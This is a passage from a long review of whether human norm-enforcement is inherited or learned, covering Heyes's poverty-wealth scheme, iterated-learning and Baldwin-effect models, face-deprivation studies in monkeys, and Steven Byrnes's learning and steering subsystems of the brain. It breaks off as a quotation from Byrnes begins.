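Heyes extends the argument from the poverty of the stimulus into what she calls a poverty–wealth scheme for finding the source of a psychological trait. Researchers first ask whether a child's surroundings contain enough usable information to account for the trait. Too little information (poverty) suggests genetic inheritance, while enough (wealth) suggests learning. If the trait seems to be learned, researchers then check whether it varies with what children can find out for themselves, which suggests nurture, or with what they can learn only from other people, which suggests culture.

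Heyes suggests comparing different ages, individuals or groups within a society, whole societies, and species. Researchers can also train people and see what changes. These comparisons provide most of the evidence, because plentiful information in a child's environment is only weak evidence of learning when she may never have needed it.

Her evidence on explicit reasoning about norms shows how the comparisons work. This reasoning draws on mindreading, which psychologists often test by asking a child where someone will look for an object that was moved while that person was away. Children in the United States typically pass at four or five, but 38 percent of 12- to 14-year-olds on the island of Nguna in Vanuatu fail. Among people aged 5 to 86, scores on tests of moral reasoning rise with years of formal education. People who stay longer in education differ in other ways too, including genetically,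 so a third finding is more useful. Six-year-olds usually can't work out the moral of a story, but they can when they explain the story to an adult. An experimenter can decide which children do the explaining, so this result can't be put down to a genetic difference between the groups.

All of this concerns the upper layer of Heyes's account and supports her view that culture contributes to that layer. The main question about the lower layer is whether its processes are specific to norms, and on this question she relies on three other lines of research.

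The psychologists Adam Bear and Joshua Knobe invented a hunting tool called a "stagnar". They showed adults stagnars of various lengths and told them how good each one was for hunting. The adults' idea of a normal stagnar reflected both how common and how good each length was. Children also blend what is common with what is good. When researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a certain kind of music was common in a group, the children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, with explanations like "that's not allowed". In 30 European countries, adults who thought more people committed a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, also tended to think it more justifiable.

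Heyes argues that if a mechanism were dedicated to what people *should* do, information about what they *usually* do would not affect its judgements so pervasively. That doesn't seem to follow, because frequency is evidence about norms. Suppose people break a binding norm on one occasion in 20 and a habit on one in five. Each conforming act then multiplies the odds that the behaviour is a norm rather than a habit by 0.95/0.8, and ten in a row raise them more than fivefold. A mechanism that evolved to learn norms might well use that information. Heyes anticipates a defence of this kind and calls it a fudge unless its supporters specify when such errors would have been useful to our ancestors. But a learner who uses frequency sensibly isn't making an error. The findings count against a mechanism that takes in only approval and disapproval, but much less against one that also tracks what is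 common.

Other studies measured brain activity as adults learned whether other people agreed with their ratings of faces or pieces of music. Agreement activated the brain's reward system, and disagreement activated areas that process punishment. In a more detailed study from 2022, people learned either which of two options a group preferred or which of two boxes earned more points. Both kinds of learning relied on the same dopamine-dependent mechanisms. This is good evidence that learning what a group likes does not need its own learning rule.

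But a common taste in music is not a rule, and Heyes acknowledges that an opponent could raise this objection. The studies also leave open why agreement is rewarding. The adults could have inherited this bias, which the table lists under reward, or learned over many years that agreement brings benefits. In her reply to commentators, *Rethinking Norm Psychology in Good Company*, Heyes (2022) accepts that social and non-social learning can use the same algorithm in partly different brain areas. Her claim that the early processes are general concerns the algorithm, so "the same mechanism" need not mean the same brain areas.

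People tend to read real rules as forbidding acts, such as dropping litter, rather than as requiring outcomes, such as a clean park. They also tend to assume that anything not forbidden is allowed. Shaun Nichols and colleagues have used Bayesian models and experiments to show that general-purpose reasoning could produce both tendencies, even though they look like candidates for an inherited moral grammar.

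For example, suppose a narrow rule forbids dropping litter, a wide rule also forbids leaving other people's litter on the ground, and the two offences are equally common. Every reprimand would be for dropping litter under the narrow rule, but only about half would be under the wide one. A child who hears four reprimands, all for dropping litter, should multiply her odds in favour of the narrow rule by 2⁴, or 16. She does not need to be told that the wide rule is wrong, but she must be able to think of both rules, and Nichols relies on inherited concepts for that. His models therefore reduce the need for norm-specific expectations but still assume a good deal of inherited structure in the hypotheses a child can consider.

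### What counts as a norm, and as enough information?

A bias can be called specific to norms only if researchers agree on what a norm is. Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, argue that they don't. Some theorists say that following a norm requires a mental rule. Others say it requires a motive to comply for its own sake, a distinctive feeling of obligation, or a grasp of shared goals. Each theory explains a slightly different ability. A chimpanzee that intervenes to stop an infanticide follows a norm under some of these definitions but not others.

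Westra and Andrews propose starting with what communities do, and define a normative regularity as "a socially maintained pattern of behavioral conformity within a community". Queueing counts because people react badly to somebody who pushes in, whereas opening doors with the right hand doesn't, because nobody minds if you use the left. People could learn such regularities by instruction, by working out what others expect, by copying the majority or by simple reward learning. In reward learning, for instance, somebody who stands still on an escalator while everyone else walks gets jostled and soon starts walking too, without needing any idea of a rule. Some regularities, such as those about caring for infants, may also draw on inherited dispositions.

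If they are right, the question "How strong is the bias towards norms?" has no single answer. The bias might be strong for one norm and absent for another, and two people might follow the same norm through different processes. The worked example would apply to the child who wonders whether waiting is compulsory, but not to the person on the escalator. This objection seems right, and it makes the restated dispute harder to settle, because a researcher would have to name a regularity and an age group before asking about biases. The instinct account could still be true of some norms, though its supporters meant it to cover norms in general.

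The other difficulty is that what counts as "enough information" depends on the learner, although Heyes notes in her reply that three commentaries commended the poverty–wealth scheme and none challenged it. In the worked example, three disapproved deviations bring one child to odds of 27 to 1 and leave another at 3 to 1. The number of hypotheses a child considers also matters. If each clear yes-or-no observation rules out half the remaining possibilities, a child who considers four equally likely rules needs two observations, while a child who considers 1,024 needs ten. A defender of the gadget account can therefore find wealth by assuming a well-prepared learner, and a defender of the instinct account can find poverty by assuming an unprepared one.

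The two sides therefore need to specify the learner before they measure the information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language*, a critic of a poverty argument about language has to show either that learners don't really acquire the knowledge in question or that their environment contains enough information for it. To make the second reply about norms, researchers would need a model of general-purpose learning with stated biases and a record of what children see and hear. They could then check whether the model learns to protest from that record alone. Heyes has described the kind of learner she has in mind, but nobody seems to have run this test.

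Children may also need less information than it seems. Chater and Christiansen (2010) argue that learning an aspect of culture is much easier than learning about nature. Someone studying the tides has to describe them correctly, while a child learning a greeting only has to arrive at the same one as other people, who have much the same biases as she does. Her first guess is often right because earlier children made the same guess. Children could therefore seem remarkably well prepared to learn norms because the biases of earlier children have shaped those norms.

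### How weak biases become near-universal customs

Researchers have mostly studied this kind of adaptation in language, using models of iterated learning, in which each person learns from the behaviour of someone who learned in the same way. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who all use Bayes' rule. Each learner sees data from the previous one, settles on a language and produces data for the next.

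The outcome depends on how learners choose a language. A sampler who is 75 percent sure of a language adopts it with 75 percent probability, while a maximiser always adopts the likeliest one. Griffiths and Kalish proved that in a chain of samplers, the probability that a learner speaks a given language converges on its prior probability, however much data passes between generations. In a chain of maximisers, the outcome depends on both the prior and the amount of data.

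With only two options, the long-run share of one of them depends on how often learners switch in each direction. For "norm" and "habit", the formula is

share of norm = (rate of habit → norm) / (rate of habit → norm + rate of norm → habit).

Suppose each child in a chain watches one adult respond to three deviations from a custom, decides whether the custom is a norm or a habit, and later responds to deviations accordingly. As before, adults disapprove of a deviation with probability 0.6 if they think the custom is a norm and 0.2 if they think it is a habit. The children are maximisers who start out 60 percent confident that any custom is a norm, which is odds of 1.5. One disapproval and two ignored deviations multiply the odds by 3 × ½ × ½ = 0.75, which lowers them to 1.125 and still favours "norm". A child therefore decides on "habit" only if the adult ignores all three deviations. If the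 adult thinks the custom is a norm, this happens with probability 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. If the adult thinks it is a habit, the child wrongly decides on "norm" with probability 1 − 0.8³, or 48.8 percent. In the long run, the share of children who decide on "norm" is 0.488/(0.488 + 0.064), or 88 percent.

Children who start at 50 percent need two disapprovals to decide on "norm", and the same calculation gives a very different result.

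| Starting confidence that a custom is a norm | Long-run share of "norm" with samplers | Long-run share of "norm" with maximisers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 23% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% |

A small difference between learners has become a large difference between cultures. A large difference between learners can also disappear, since maximisers with any starting confidence from 58 to 85 percent all end up at 88 percent. An anthropologist who found that nearly everyone treated customs as norms therefore could not infer how strong the children's bias was.

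Simon Kirby, Mike Dowman and Thomas Griffiths concluded in 2007 that, in language, the strength of a bias may be unrelated to how widespread its effect is. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* explains that cultural transmission can amplify a weak bias until nearly every language shows its effect.

Bill Thompson, Kirby and Kenny Smith let the bias evolve. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* describes their model, in which a learner has, for example, 100 genes, and the proportion of one variant among them sets the learner's bias towards one of two types of language. People who share a language type with more of the population have more children. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* reports the results from two starting points. In one population, everybody could learn only Type 1 languages. In the other, nobody had any preference,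 though Type 1 was slightly more common at first. Both populations ended up with a very weak inherited bias, and almost everyone in both spoke a Type 1 language. Once culture amplifies a weak bias, a stronger one makes hardly any difference to what people speak, so natural selection does little to maintain a strong one.

Amplification doesn't always happen, as the samplers show. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* reviews models in which learners differ. In one, by Danielle Navarro and colleagues, the learners with the strongest biases disproportionately influenced the language the whole chain ended up speaking. A custom could therefore reflect the strong biases of a few people rather than a weak bias that everyone shares.

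Experiments show that real people can produce the effect. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes a study in which Smith and Elizabeth Wonnacott taught adults a miniature language for scenes with moving animals. The language varied unpredictably, and each adult learned from what the previous one had produced. Individual adults reproduced most of the variation, but it gradually disappeared along the chain. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) passed invented systems of colour words from person to person in a similar way, and the systems came to resemble those of real languages. All these participants already spoke a language, so their biases may have been partly learned.

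Norms differ from colour words in that a powerful person can impose a norm that suits nobody else's biases, and people sometimes keep a norm they would all like to drop. Even so, the models show that the existence of norms in all societies does not imply that children inherit a strong bias towards norms. A weak bias might be enough, and it might not be specific to norms.

### Biases that neural networks acquire

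An artificial neural network consists of simple units and learns by adjusting the strengths, or weights, of the connections between them. Its designers can train a bias into it and keep a full record of that training, which nobody can do with a child.

Griffiths and colleagues describe a method called meta-learning, in which a network is trained on many small tasks, each with a few examples to learn from and some new cases to test it. In one version, training adjusts the network's starting weights so that it can learn a new task with little further training. These starting weights act like a Bayesian prior. If the training tasks group objects by shape, the network acquires a bias towards shape, but if the designers change the labels so that colour matters instead, the same network acquires a bias towards colour. In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths used meta-learning to give a network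 a prior that let it learn artificial formal languages from a few examples.

Someone who observed such a network only from the start of a new task would see it generalize correctly from very little data. They could correctly conclude from a poverty-of-the-stimulus argument that the network already had a learning bias, but not where that bias came from. Psychologists who test three-year-olds are in the same position, because the network's practice tasks could correspond to either the evolution of the species or the child's first three years.

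This shows what is possible, but children may do it differently. Large language models learn from trillions of words, while Griffiths and colleagues estimate that a child learns from 10 to 100 million. Networks trained on as few words as a child hears perform much worse, which suggests that they lack some biases that children have.

Futrell and Mahowald, who study language with such models, also warn against taking the models' success as refuting innate biases. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), they argue that it counts against the narrower idea that learning a language requires biases that are both specific to language and absolute. The networks' biases are mostly soft, making some conclusions more likely without ruling out the rest. In one study, for example, networks could learn variants of English that break the usual patterns of human language, but every variant was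 harder for them to learn than English. A bias towards norms could be soft in the same way. A child might find it easier to learn that a custom is compulsory than that it is optional, and still be able to learn either.

In *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?*, Kumar (2026) uses the comparison with networks to argue that humans inherit a bias toward following instructions. Language models become good at this after "instruction tuning", which is further training on many examples of instructions with suitable responses. Kumar suggests that evolution did something similar for humans, who can often perform a new task correctly the first time somebody explains it, while macaques may need many practice trials. Dogs offer some support for a genetic source. Dog puppies follow human pointing better than wolf pups of similar age, presumably because people bred dogs for such skills.

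Kumar reports no new data, and the comparison with language models suggests another explanation. Children may acquire their readiness to follow instructions from examples, as the models did. By the time a child can follow an explanation of a new game, adults have been telling her what to do for years.

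## How can the dispute be restated as claims about developmental robustness?

Parents and teachers usually want to know whether a child would turn out the same if she were raised differently, and knowing which biases she brings to learning doesn't tell them. That is a question about developmental robustness, the degree to which an outcome stays the same under a stated change in the conditions of development. A trait can be robust to one change and not to another, as with the cowbird's song. A claim about robustness must therefore specify the outcome, the change in conditions, the size of that change, and the stage of development at which it occurs.

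The first blank needs care because the choice of outcome affects how robust development appears. Suppose that three-year-olds with an ordinary upbringing protest at 70 percent of Max's mistakes and at 10 percent of the same moves when they are not mistakes, while children with some other upbringing protest at 50 and 30 percent. If the outcome is protesting at mistakes, most of it has survived. But if the outcome is telling mistakes from permitted moves, two-thirds of it has gone, because the gap between the two rates has shrunk from 60 points to 20.

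The size and timing of a disruption matter too. A child who hears half the usual amount of talk about rules may do as well as anyone, while a child who hears none may not. Losing that talk at age two may do more harm than at twelve.

### Four changes to a child's upbringing

The table fills in the blanks for the child who meets Max. In every row, an adult has told her the rule of the game, and the outcome is that she objects more to Max's moves when they break the rule.

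| Change | Size and stage | Instinct account | Gadget account | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less conversation about rules | half the usual amount, from birth to three | she still objects | she still objects, but may reason less well about rules later | only correlations between how parents and children talk |
| No peers | no other children, from birth to three | she still objects | she still objects, if adults show approval and disapproval | apparently none |
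| Different rules | any rule she can understand, taught at three | she enforces the new rule | she enforces the new rule | three-year-olds enforced the invented rules of daxing |
| No punishment | nobody scolds, frowns or turns cold when someone breaks a rule, from birth to three | she still objects | she objects much less | apparently none |

The two accounts make clearly different predictions only in the last row, and even those predictions are less firm than they look in the table. Heyes thinks a surprising move alone can make a child unfriendly, so some protest might remain. Sripada and Stich think punishment may be one of the signals that a norm is in force, so a child who had never seen punishment might treat the rule of the game as mere information.

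No experimenter could ethically fill that cell. It would also be hard to fill, because the adults would have to hide their annoyance for three years, and people reveal their norms without meaning to. It would be easier to have adults respond cheerfully to every wrong move in a new game for one afternoon. But if the children protested anyway, three years of earlier corrections could explain it. An experiment that makes a small, late change can't show that an outcome is robust to a large, early one.

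### Monkeys who had never seen a face

In *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, Sugita (2008) kept infant monkeys from seeing any face for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys were then shown photographs, they preferred human and monkey faces and could tell individuals of both species apart. Each monkey then saw only human or only monkey faces for a month. The monkeys soon became selectively good at telling apart faces of the species they had seen, and had great difficulty regaining the ability to distinguish faces of the other species.

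Sugita's study of monkeys seemed to show that an interest in faces, and some skill with them, are robust to never having seen a face. McKone, Crookes and Kanwisher (2008) counted this among several findings that had overturned the view that face recognition develops mainly through experience.

Nine years later, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) reported a different result in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*. They raised three macaques by hand, and everyone who handled them wore a welder's mask. The monkeys had toys, furry surrogate mothers and several play sessions a day, and they could hear and smell other monkeys behind a curtain. By 200 days old, normally reared macaques have face patches, small brain areas that respond more to faces than to objects. The three face-deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent face patches or none.

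Other outcomes were robust to the same change. The deprived monkeys had normal brain areas for bodies and scenes, and a normal layout of the visual field across their brains. Their hand areas, however, were larger than usual, averaging 311 cubic millimetres instead of 202. Hands were the most interesting body parts they ever saw. When shown 19 pictures in which both faces and hands were prominent, all three deprived monkeys looked longer at the hands, while all four normally reared monkeys looked longer at the faces.

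Part of the conflict with Sugita comes from the measures. Sugita compared faces with objects, and a monkey could prefer faces to objects and still prefer hands to faces. Arcaro and colleagues also point out that Sugita's deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces or ability to tell them apart. Both were significant in the normally reared monkeys. This weakens Sugita's conclusion, though a nonsignificant difference may still be real. The review *Face processing in animal models* still cites Sugita's study as evidence of a response to faces that needs no experience.

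A defender of inherited face patches can say that the deprived monkeys started out with them and lost them through lack of use. Arcaro and colleagues reply that normal monkeys have no face patches at birth either, since the patches emerge over the first five or six months. They propose that infants learn to look at faces because faces come with food and comfort, and that this looking then shapes a part of the brain that already handles the centre of the visual field. They admit that their results would also fit an inherited tendency that disappears without experience, but they think this would be hard to distinguish from learning.

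The two readings agree about robustness, however. Normal face patches do not develop in monkeys who see almost no faces for most of their first year. The deprived monkeys did see some faces after they were 90 days old, during tests that took up at most two hours a week. The timing of exposure also seems to matter. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, which reviews this work, the monkeys' face-selective regions never became as strong as normal, even after later exposure to faces. A sensitive period may have ended by then.

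### Crying babies and reversed smiles

Newborns often start to cry when they hear another baby crying, and many psychologists consider this an inherited, primitive form of empathy. As *Contagious Crying Revisited* recounts, Simner found in 1971 that three-day-olds cried more at the cry of a baby about their own age than at white noise, an artificial cry or the cry of an older infant.

Heyes adds that Simner's newborns cried more at recordings of their own cries than at those of another newborn. She argues that inherited empathy should produce the opposite result, since empathy is a response to someone else, and that a six-month-old's cry should affect newborns as much as another newborn's does. In her view, babies learn to cry contagiously from hearing themselves. An upset baby repeatedly hears her own crying, until the sound alone upsets her. An older infant's cry presumably has less effect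 because it sounds less like the newborn's own.

But *Lifespan differences in emotional contagion while watching emotion-eliciting videos* reports that this research has generally found the opposite, with newborns crying sooner at other newborns' cries than at their own. If that is right, Heyes loses her most striking evidence. She would still have the weaker response to older infants' cries, but an inherited response could also be tuned to the cries of newborns, or newborns might find some noises more unpleasant than others. The babies had also had little time to learn. PsyPost's *Newborn brains respond more strongly to crying than to speech, study finds* explains that they hear speech for months before birth but hear crying only afterwards, although a newborn can hear a lot of its own crying in three days.

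Even clear results would provide little evidence about robustness, because Simner changed the sounds that babies heard in a test, not the conditions in which they had developed. Gottlieb could change those conditions for ducklings by muting them before they hatched, but researchers could not ethically do the same to babies.

A 1982 experiment by Basil Englis and colleagues changed people's experience, though only slightly and only in adulthood. Adults usually smile a little at a smile and grimace a little at a grimace. In a game, Englis's participants saw smiles while grimacing, or grimaces while smiling, 16 times. Recordings from their face muscles showed that they became more likely than other people to grimace at a smile and to smile at a grimace.

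Adults' matching of other people's expressions is not robust to 16 reversed pairings. Heyes thinks this is hard to explain if matching depends on an inherited mechanism, because 16 trials is very little training and nobody rewarded the reversed responses. But the players may have learned something narrower, such as what an opponent's smile meant in that game, and gone on matching their friends' smiles. Heyes's argument also assumes that an inherited response should be hard to change.

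### Robust skills that people learn

A skill can be robust and still be learned. Lehrman's objection to deprivation experiments implies that a learner who loses one influence may still acquire the skill through others. Suppose a child can learn a rule from her parents, her siblings or her teachers, and that each of these three sources has an independent 80 percent chance of teaching it to her by age five. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 percent. Without siblings it is still 96 percent. A psychologist who compared children without siblings to children with them would find the outcome very robust, although every child who knew the rule had learned it.

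A learner can even do without the experience that seems most relevant. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, removed every image containing a face from the training set of an image-recognition network. The network still recognised and distinguished faces about as well as usual, because it had learned enough from other images. Some of its units still responded selectively to faces, though less exclusively. Macaques reared without seeing faces did not develop normal face patches, so a monkey's brain evidently doesn't work quite like this network. But the result shows that a skill can be entirely learned and still be robust to the loss of its most obvious source.

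Teaching is different because it can respond to the change. If a boy is slow to read, his teachers may give him extra lessons until he catches up with the class. His reading is robust to his slow start because other people noticed it and helped. Adults do the same with norms when they correct one child ten times for something another child picked up at once. If they were too tired or busy to do so, the outcome might no longer be robust.

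It therefore helps to ask whether a child learns something *about* people or *from* them. Heyes compares reading with recognising a face from the overall arrangement of its features. Children need to see faces to develop face recognition, but the people they look at don't need to have the skill. Children could learn it among adults who had lost it through brain injury, but they could not learn to read aloud from adults who can't read. So a skill that people learn from one another can be robust for centuries and then disappear within a generation if the adults lose it. If norm enforcement is a gadget, it could be lost in the same way, however reliably it develops today.

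### Unlearned traits that change

An unlearned trait is not necessarily robust. Nobody learns to have skin, yet Shea notes that normal skin needs vitamin C in the diet. In *The Innate Plasticity of Bodies and Minds*, Meunier and Reynaud (2017) retell the zoologist Everhard Slijper's 1942 account of a goat born with paralysed forelegs. The goat learned to get about on its hind legs. Dissection showed that many of its bones and muscles, including its hip bones, resembled those of mammals that normally walk upright, even though their form was not learned.

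Unlearned behaviour can also be temporary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist William James listed about forty human instincts in 1890 and thought most of them exist only to start habits and then fade. If James was right about any of them, a response that Englis's players could reverse in 16 trials might still have begun as an instinct. The experiment shows how easily adults' responses change, but not how babies first acquire them.

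### How learning can guide evolution

Some traits may have started as learned skills and later come to develop reliably without learning. Darwin thought habits could sometimes become hereditary. By the 1890s August Weismann had convinced many other biologists that nothing an animal learns can alter the hereditary material it passes on. James Mark Baldwin, Conwy Lloyd Morgan and Henry Fairfield Osborn then looked for a way natural selection alone could make learned habits seem to become hereditary.

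The Baldwin effect is the idea that learning keeps animals alive in new conditions, which gives natural selection time to favour those that need to learn less. When a trait comes to develop without the experience it once required, biologists call this genetic assimilation. Waddington's flies, which at first grew a second thorax only after exposure to ether and later grew one without it, are an example that involves no learning.

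In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan built a simple model of how this could happen. Each individual has 20 genetic settings, and each setting is 0, 1 or "?", where "?" means that the individual has to find the value by learning. Only one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible patterns of 0s and 1s is useful, and 19 right settings are no better than none.

Without learning, natural selection can't favour individuals who are close to the right pattern, because everyone who lacks the exact pattern does equally badly. In a population of 1,000 individuals with random 0s and 1s, the chance that anyone has the right pattern is about 0.1 percent.

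Now suppose that half the settings in the first generation are question marks, a quarter are right and a quarter are wrong. About three individuals in 1,000 have no wrong settings, since 0.75²⁰ is 0.0032. Each individual can try up to 1,000 random guesses at its open settings. The chance that somebody finds the pattern in the first generation is then about 43 percent. An individual that finds it sooner has more offspring, according to the formula

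fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − trials used) / 1,000.

The table gives the average fitness of an individual whose fixed settings are all right.

| Open settings | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.01 |
| 15 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20 |

Learning lets natural selection favour individuals with only some of the right settings in their genes, when otherwise only the complete set would give an advantage. An individual with ten settings open to learning and the rest right does much better than one with fifteen open, so right settings spread and replace open ones. Selection favours individuals who have less to learn, but nothing they learn passes into their genes.

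However, replacing the last five question marks raises fitness by only 0.6 out of 20. Once learning is quick, selection does little to replace it, and chance can leave some settings permanently open. Inman Harvey showed in 1993 that this is why some question marks persist in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

### When it pays to keep learning

Learning is even quicker with help from other people. *The forces at hand* (Le, 2026) adds this help to the model, along with a changing environment. Learners can observe successful members of the previous generation, which makes their guesses more accurate. In each generation, one of the 20 right values also flips with probability ψ. An individual born with the old value fixed cannot change it, while one with an open setting can learn the new value.

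Let F(q) be the average fitness of an individual with q open settings and the rest right. Le shows that leaving one more setting open changes expected fitness by

(ψ/20) × [F(q + 1) − 1] − [1 − ψ(20 − q)/20] × [F(q) − F(q + 1)].

The first term is the benefit. It is the chance that the flip hits this particular setting, multiplied by what the individual saves by being able to relearn it. The second term is the cost of having one more thing to learn. For an individual with ten open settings, the formula gives these results:

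| Accuracy of each guess | If nothing ever changes | If one value flips in 5% of generations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing alone) | −2.90 | 0.01 − 2.83 = −2.82 |
| 90% (guided by others) | −0.006 | 0.047 − 0.006 = +0.041 |

If the environment never changes, staying open to learning has no benefit, however good the guidance is. Le concludes that environmental change is the reason to stay open to learning, and that social learning only reduces the disadvantage of doing so. This is slightly too strong, because guidance also raises the benefit from 0.01 to 0.047 in the right-hand column, where a quick learner gains more from being able to relearn.

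Le's simulations support this. In an unchanging environment, selection worked against open settings in all 132 runs, at every strength of social learning. When one value flipped in 5 percent of generations and learners relied fully on guidance, selection favoured open settings in all 12 runs. Populations without social learning rarely lasted long enough to benefit. Even when a value flipped in only one generation in 200, three-quarters of these populations lost the pattern altogether. The model exaggerates this danger because it has no mutation, and a population that loses the pattern can never recover it.

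The simulations also show why the fact that children still have to learn something is not evidence that their ancestors were better off learning it. Le started populations with 20, 50 and 80 percent of their settings open and left the environment unchanged. With full reliance on guidance, they ended up with about 30, 58 and 83 percent open. Selection had nearly stopped acting and the populations had stayed roughly where they began, but somebody who saw only the final population might think that evolution had favoured learning.

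### Have norms sunk into the genes?

The model gives a reason to separate the content of norms from the ability to handle them. Rules change over time, so a child born with last century's rules would be badly off, and both accounts already hold that children learn them. But human groups have presumably had some rules, and some anger at people who broke them, for a very long time. Selection could in principle build in a fact that stable, and this is the best argument the instinct account can draw from the model.

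If children learn quickly to enforce rules from the adults around them, an inherited readiness would help them very little. In the table, an extra open setting leaves a well-guided learner only 0.006 worse off in an unchanging world. Selection might remove a disadvantage that small over many generations, or chance might outweigh it. We can't predict which, because nobody knows how much worse off a child was if she learned to enforce norms late, or how soon children learned to do so among early humans.

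Norms also differ from the pattern in the model. Their benefit doesn't come all at once when a person gets the twentieth detail right, and whether a norm is worth following depends on how many other people follow it. Le warns that the results may not carry over to problems where partial success has some value. More generally, Samuel Scheiner, Michael Barfield and Robert Holt concluded from their own models in 2017 that genetic assimilation as Baldwin's contemporaries imagined it is probably too slow to be common.

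Heyes complains that researchers often skip this question. Those who study how genes and culture evolve together say that living in groups with norms put pressure on human psychology, then assume "without comment" that the pressure changed people's genes. Cultural selection could have met the same pressure. One of Le's experiments shows that copying can do more than preserve what people already know. When learners made no independent guesses and each copied one parent, none of 12 populations found the pattern, but 10 of 12 did when they copied five individuals from the most successful tenth of the previous generation.

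Heyes accepts that learned skills can have genetic consequences. In 2020, she, Nick Chater and Dominic Dwyer argued for "peripheral Baldwinisation", the view that genetic evolution has mostly adjusted the processes that feed information into learning, such as what people notice, and has left the central learning processes general. The human fear of snakes fits this pattern because it seems to depend on attention. A gadget would then stay learned, while the attention that helps children acquire it would become partly inherited.

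Le finds some support for this. When attention to others could evolve in the model, it rose to 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, because more attentive individuals learned faster. But attention was the only part of the learning process that could evolve in that simulation, so the result can't show that the central parts would have stayed the same if they could evolve too.

The two views make different predictions for the last row of the grid. Suppose a girl had grown up among people who followed rules but never minded when someone broke them. If evolution has built in only attention, she should notice an angry face as quickly as any other child but have little urge to correct Max. If it has built in a motive to enforce rules, she should tell him that he is doing it wrong, even though she has never heard anyone say such a thing.

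## Does a brain-like AGI design separate built-in parts from learned ones?

If evolution built in a motive to correct Max, some circuit in the child's brain must react when he breaks the rules of daxing. But researchers invented daxing, and the child learned its rules only minutes earlier. How could a circuit that her genes specify respond to something she understands only because she learned it?

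Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked on this kind of problem since 2019. He is interested in brain-like AGI, a hypothetical artificial general intelligence with learning algorithms and motivational signals similar to the human brain's. People often care about others for their own sake, and Byrnes thinks engineers who understood how this happens would have a better chance of making such an AI care about people. His account divides the brain into parts that must learn everything useful they do and parts that work without such learning. This division sounds a lot like the distinction between learned and innate.

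### The two subsystems

In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, a chapter of an online series begun in 2022 and revised in 2026, Byrnes proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume "learns from scratch". He calls this part the Learning Subsystem. It includes the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and the striatum beneath it, which together make up about 80 percent of the brain, and the cerebellum at the back, which makes up about 10 percent. Byrnes defines these regions broadly enough to include the hippocampus, which stores memories, and the amygdala, which is involved in fear.

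The rest is the Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. In Byrnes's view, genes specify its circuits, which supply reflexes and basic drives such as hunger. It also sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem. *Two subsystems*, the next chapter, suggests that this is why squirrels learn to bury nuts and people learn to seek status, even though their cortexes are similar.

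Each subsystem has its own way of processing what the animal sees. A dark shape that expands overhead often means that a bird is attacking, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes the mouse run. A young mouse's visual cortex couldn't do this job because it first has to learn to recognise shapes, and nothing fixes in advance which of its neurons will respond to an expanding dark shape.

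### What counts as learning from scratch

A part of the brain learns from scratch if its outputs are at first no more helpful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning during the animal's life. The hippocampus is a simple example, since recalling memories is no use to an animal that has none. An artificial neural network with random starting weights also learns from scratch.

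The definition allows genes to specify a great deal:

- the rules by which connections change with experience
- the rules by which the network turns its inputs into outputs
- the large-scale wiring between areas
- settings such as the speed of learning, which can change with age and so produce sensitive periods

The built-in learning algorithms can be as complicated as one likes. Byrnes says that a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still learn from scratch, though he doubts that the real one is like that. Learning from scratch excludes only useful content at the start. On this definition, a newborn's cortex might be very well prepared to learn faces, but it couldn't yet recognise one.

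An animal can learn a behavior from scratch without learning it from its surroundings. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can distinguish good song from bad but contains no instructions for singing. The bird tries out sounds, its brainstem rewards the better ones, and its Learning Subsystem gradually learns the song. The bird would sing normally even if it grew up alone, so Lorenz would have called its song innate even though the bird had learned it.

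Experience can also change the Steering Subsystem. One connection in the mouse hypothalamus strengthens when the mouse wins fights, which makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes doesn't count this as learning from scratch, because the circuit adjusts one setting instead of building up a skill from thousands or millions of adjustable values. He accepts that there could be intermediate cases.

### Concepts without labels

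Suppose your acquaintance Rita says something about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it hurts. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes uses this example to show why social instincts are hard to explain if the cortex learns from scratch. The problem arises in five steps:

1. The hurt comes from a drive to be liked, which depends on circuits in the Steering Subsystem.
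2. No simple feature of Rita's voice or face marks her remark as an insult. You have to know about Rita, politics and what people imply.
3. You learned all of this, so your cortex represents it as patterns of activity.
4. The patterns have no labels, and which neurons carry them depends on what you have learned.
5. Your genes therefore can't wire the neurons for "Rita thinks I'm stupid" directly to the circuit that makes you feel hurt.

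Saying that you learned the connection doesn't help much, because a learning process needs a signal that shows when its answer is right. The Steering Subsystem would have to produce that signal without understanding the remark. Byrnes calls this a symbol-grounding problem, a term that usually refers to how symbols get their meaning. The thought "a friend is upset" raises this problem twice, because the brain has to identify both the friend and the feeling.

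Byrnes admits that one could avoid the problem by rejecting the idea that the cortex learns from scratch, but he prefers to look for a mechanism that could solve it.

### From a face to a reward

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) is the latest version of his proposal. It combines simple visual detectors in the brainstem, supervised learning in the amygdala, and brainstem control over attention and the speed of learning. Byrnes explained how these could fit together when he first published *Neuroscience of human social instincts* in 2024:

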